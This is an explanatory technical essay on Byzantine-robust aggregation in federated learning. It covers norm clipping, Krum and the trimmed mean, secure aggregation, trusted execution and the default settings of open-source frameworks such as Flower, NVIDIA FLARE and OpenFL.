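Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these shares of compromised clients on three datasets, with 1,000 to 34,000 clients and 25 or 50 of them in each round. They considered only attacks that lower overall accuracy, so the results do not cover backdoors. Norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean each lost at most one percentage point of accuracy at the shares they consider realistic. In most settings, this also held with 1% of clients compromised.

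The researchers conclude that norm clipping is sufficient, and it also requires much less computation. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or 21 million comparisons in a round of 6,500 phones, whereas clipping measures each update once. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, 0.1% of clients sent arbitrary updates. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, while clipping lost up to five points.

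Without an attack, plain averaging and clipping both reached 86.6% on CIFAR-10 at α = 1. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, the coordinate-wise median 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. The trimmed mean also reached 86.6%, but it was given the true number of attackers, zero, so it trimmed nothing.

The paper's claim that plain averaging is highly robust at realistic shares of attackers is also doubtful. On handwritten characters, the introduction gives losses of two points from poisoned data and ten from arbitrary updates, but the results section gives about five and two. On CIFAR-10, 0.01% of the 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, which cannot represent a fixed group of attackers.

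The paper's accuracy measure matters more, because it is the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. A single arbitrary update can ruin a plain average, so the reported accuracy may come from a round before the first attack. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients compromised, the server first selects an attacker after about 200 rounds on average, which leaves time to train a good model. With 6,500 phones per round and the same share compromised, 48% of rounds would include an attacker, and the first would typically arrive by the second or third round. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger rounds strengthen this attack on plain averaging.

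For consortia, they argue that arbitrary updates are not a practical threat, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. In simulations with 50 organisations, false data from a small share of users did no harm. However, a consortium may have only five members, so a single member with a faulty data system would make up 20% of the clients, and contracts do not prevent such faults. With four members, Krum cannot guarantee protection against even one faulty client, because its proof requires 2f̂ + 2 < n.

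### Gboard's clipping threshold

Gboard has used a preset threshold in production, for privacy rather than security. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) states that all new training tasks for Gboard's production language models require differential privacy. In Xu and colleagues' system, each phone shortens its update to a length of at most C, and the server adds noise in proportion to C.

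Xu and colleagues compared a fixed C with an adaptive one. In the adaptive version, each phone also reports whether its update was shorter than the server's current estimate. The server adds noise to the count of shorter updates and uses the result to move the estimate towards the median length. The new value takes effect only when the noise procedure restarts, first at round 128 and then every 1,024 rounds.

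The fixed threshold produced equally good or slightly better models and was more reliable with large rounds. The adaptive version of the German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. For British English, the estimate of C settled during training, and Xu and colleagues could then fix it at 5. They recommend the adaptive method mainly for finding a suitable constant. These results are direct production evidence on preset and adaptive thresholds, but they concern model quality and privacy, not resistance to attackers.

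Clipping also suits differential privacy better than exclusion does. The noise has to hide the largest change that one phone can make to the sum, which is C when the phones clip independently. If the server excludes clients by comparing their updates, one phone's update can also affect whether the server includes other phones' updates. That phone can then change the sum by more than C, so the server would need to add more noise.

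### Why secure aggregation blocks trust scores

Secure aggregation masks each update with random numbers that cancel in the sum. Suppose three phones hold the values 3, 5 and 40, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, as on a clock. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own.

| Phone | Value | Random numbers | Message to the server |
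|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +71, +28 | 2 |
| B | 5 | −71, +64 | 98 |
| C | 40 | −28, −64 | 48 |

The messages add up to 148, which wraps around to 48, the correct sum of the three values. Because the server cannot see the individual values, it cannot detect that phone C's was unusual. It also cannot sort the values for a trimmed mean, measure distances for Krum, compute a cosine for FLTrust or add to a client's reputation.

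Phones can still clip their own updates, but an attacker who controls a phone can skip the clipping. In the version by Xu and colleagues, the wrap-around point is just high enough to fit the sum of all honest updates. An attacker who skips clipping on one phone can move any coordinate of that sum to any value in the permitted range, including values that honest updates could reach only if all of them were at the clipping limit in the same direction.

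By 2023, only two of the more than twenty Google Gboard models in the study had used secure aggregation. The others lacked this cryptographic barrier to the server examining individual updates.

### Ways to check hidden updates

A server can recover some information by applying secure aggregation to small groups. It could divide 6,500 phones into 130 groups of 50, learn each group's sum, and take the coordinate-wise median of the sums. This weakens privacy, because the server sees totals for 50 people instead of 6,500. Like bucketing, it also reduces robustness. If 0.1% of phones are Byzantine, about 5% of groups contain an attacker. At 1.4%, half of the groups do and the median can fail, whereas a median of individual updates tolerates almost 50% Byzantine phones. The server still cannot assign trust scores to individual phones.

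Cryptographic proofs can verify individual messages. In *VFEFL* (2025), clients encrypt their models with functional encryption, which lets the server compute a chosen function of the encrypted data without reading the data. Each client attaches proofs that its encrypted model and its share of the decryption key are correct, which prevents it from blocking decryption with malformed messages. The system needs at least two honest clients and a server that follows the protocol. Clients must produce these proofs in addition to training, and the extra work burdens phones more than hospital servers. A proof that a message is well formed also cannot show that the training data are genuine. DP2Guard avoids such proofs by splitting updates between two servers, but the operator must then ensure that the servers do not combine their data.

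Another approach uses trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor that can prove which program they run. Daly and colleagues report that Google now uses them to train Gboard models. Phones upload encrypted training data, and only programs listed in a public log can decrypt and process it. The server computes the gradients inside the isolated area.

This change also prevents an attacker's phone from sending an arbitrary update or skipping the server's privacy steps, although the phone can still upload false text. The program could in principle compute a trust score for each phone, since it has access to each phone's data, but it is allowed to release only anonymised results, so the operator could not read the scores directly. The protection depends on hardware with known security weaknesses.

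Intel's OpenFL, which Daly and colleagues also describe, can use secure enclaves on the clients so the server can verify the training code before it accepts an update. This prevents a client from replacing the training program, but not from training on false data.

### Defaults in open-source software

Operators who use existing software inherit its default thresholds. Flower, an open-source library for federated learning, offers several of the standard robust rules. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025) sets the default number of malicious clients to zero and the number of updates to keep to one. Unless the operator changes these settings, Multi-Krum behaves like Krum with f̂ = 0 and discards all but one update, even though it is configured for no attackers.

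Three attackers among 16 clients can defeat these defaults. Suppose 13 benign clients send 0, two attackers send 1,400 and the third sends 100. Each client's score covers its 14 nearest neighbours, so every benign score includes one of the distant attackers and comes to 1.97 million. The attacker at 100 has the lowest score, 1.82 million, and is selected. With f̂ = 3, each score would cover 11 neighbours, and a benign client would be selected with a score of zero.

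If the operator keeps several updates, Flower weights them by the number of examples each client reports when averaging, whereas the theorems on Multi-Krum assume equal weights. An attacker whose update passes the filter could report a million examples. If the 11 other selected clients report 500 each, the attacker gets 99.5% of the weight unless the operator checks or caps the reported numbers.

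Flower Labs set the default β for the trimmed mean to 0.2, which removes 20% of the values at each end. With 16 clients, this removes three values at each end if the software rounds down. In the CIFAR-10 grid by Chen and colleagues, this setting hurt performance at α = 0.1 without attackers and still failed against four attackers. With four clients, rounding down would remove no values and leave the plain mean.

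NVIDIA FLARE, another open-source framework, uses weighted averaging by default. According to NVIDIA's *nvflare.recipe.fedavg module*, the server adds each result to a running total as it arrives, which saves memory. Krum and the exact median need all the updates at once, so an operator who wants them must supply a custom aggregator. The operator can also set a fixed weight for each client, so a consortium could reduce one member's influence by hand. The classes in NVIDIA's *nvflare.app_common.aggregators package* cover weighted averaging and custom aggregation methods, but do not include a median, a trimmed mean or Krum.

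NVIDIA's security overview lists reputation systems and Byzantine-robust aggregation among FLARE's protections, but it mostly explains certificates, site policies, data filters, encryption and trusted execution environments. Certificates make it hard for an excluded organisation to return under a new name, but they cannot detect faulty data at an approved hospital.

OpenFL also defaults to a weighted average, and OpenFL's *Override Aggregation Function* lists the median and the geometric median as alternatives.

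### What production records can show

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that applications used in practice, citing systems from Google, Apple, IBM and the Chinese bank WeBank. Gboard's phones could take part only when their timers had run out and they met conditions such as charging and having an unmetered connection. These conditions can leave some people out, but they don't depend on the content of a phone's updates. Good results from Gboard are therefore not evidence of how many benign clients a trust score would exclude.

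A lack of reported attacks is also hard to interpret, because there may have been no attackers, the defences may have worked, or nobody may have noticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a service whose model could reach 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% because of an attack. Without a reliable benchmark, its operator would assume that the model could do no better. Operators who exclude clients by trust score also have a reason to keep their rules secret, because attackers could use them to avoid exclusion. The public record therefore cannot establish how common the practice is.

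A consortium can find out more easily than a phone network how many of the clients it excludes are really faulty or malicious. When the server flags a hospital, its staff can examine the data and determine whether there is a fault or just an unusual group of patients. A phone's owner normally can't make that check, and the operator is not supposed to see the data.
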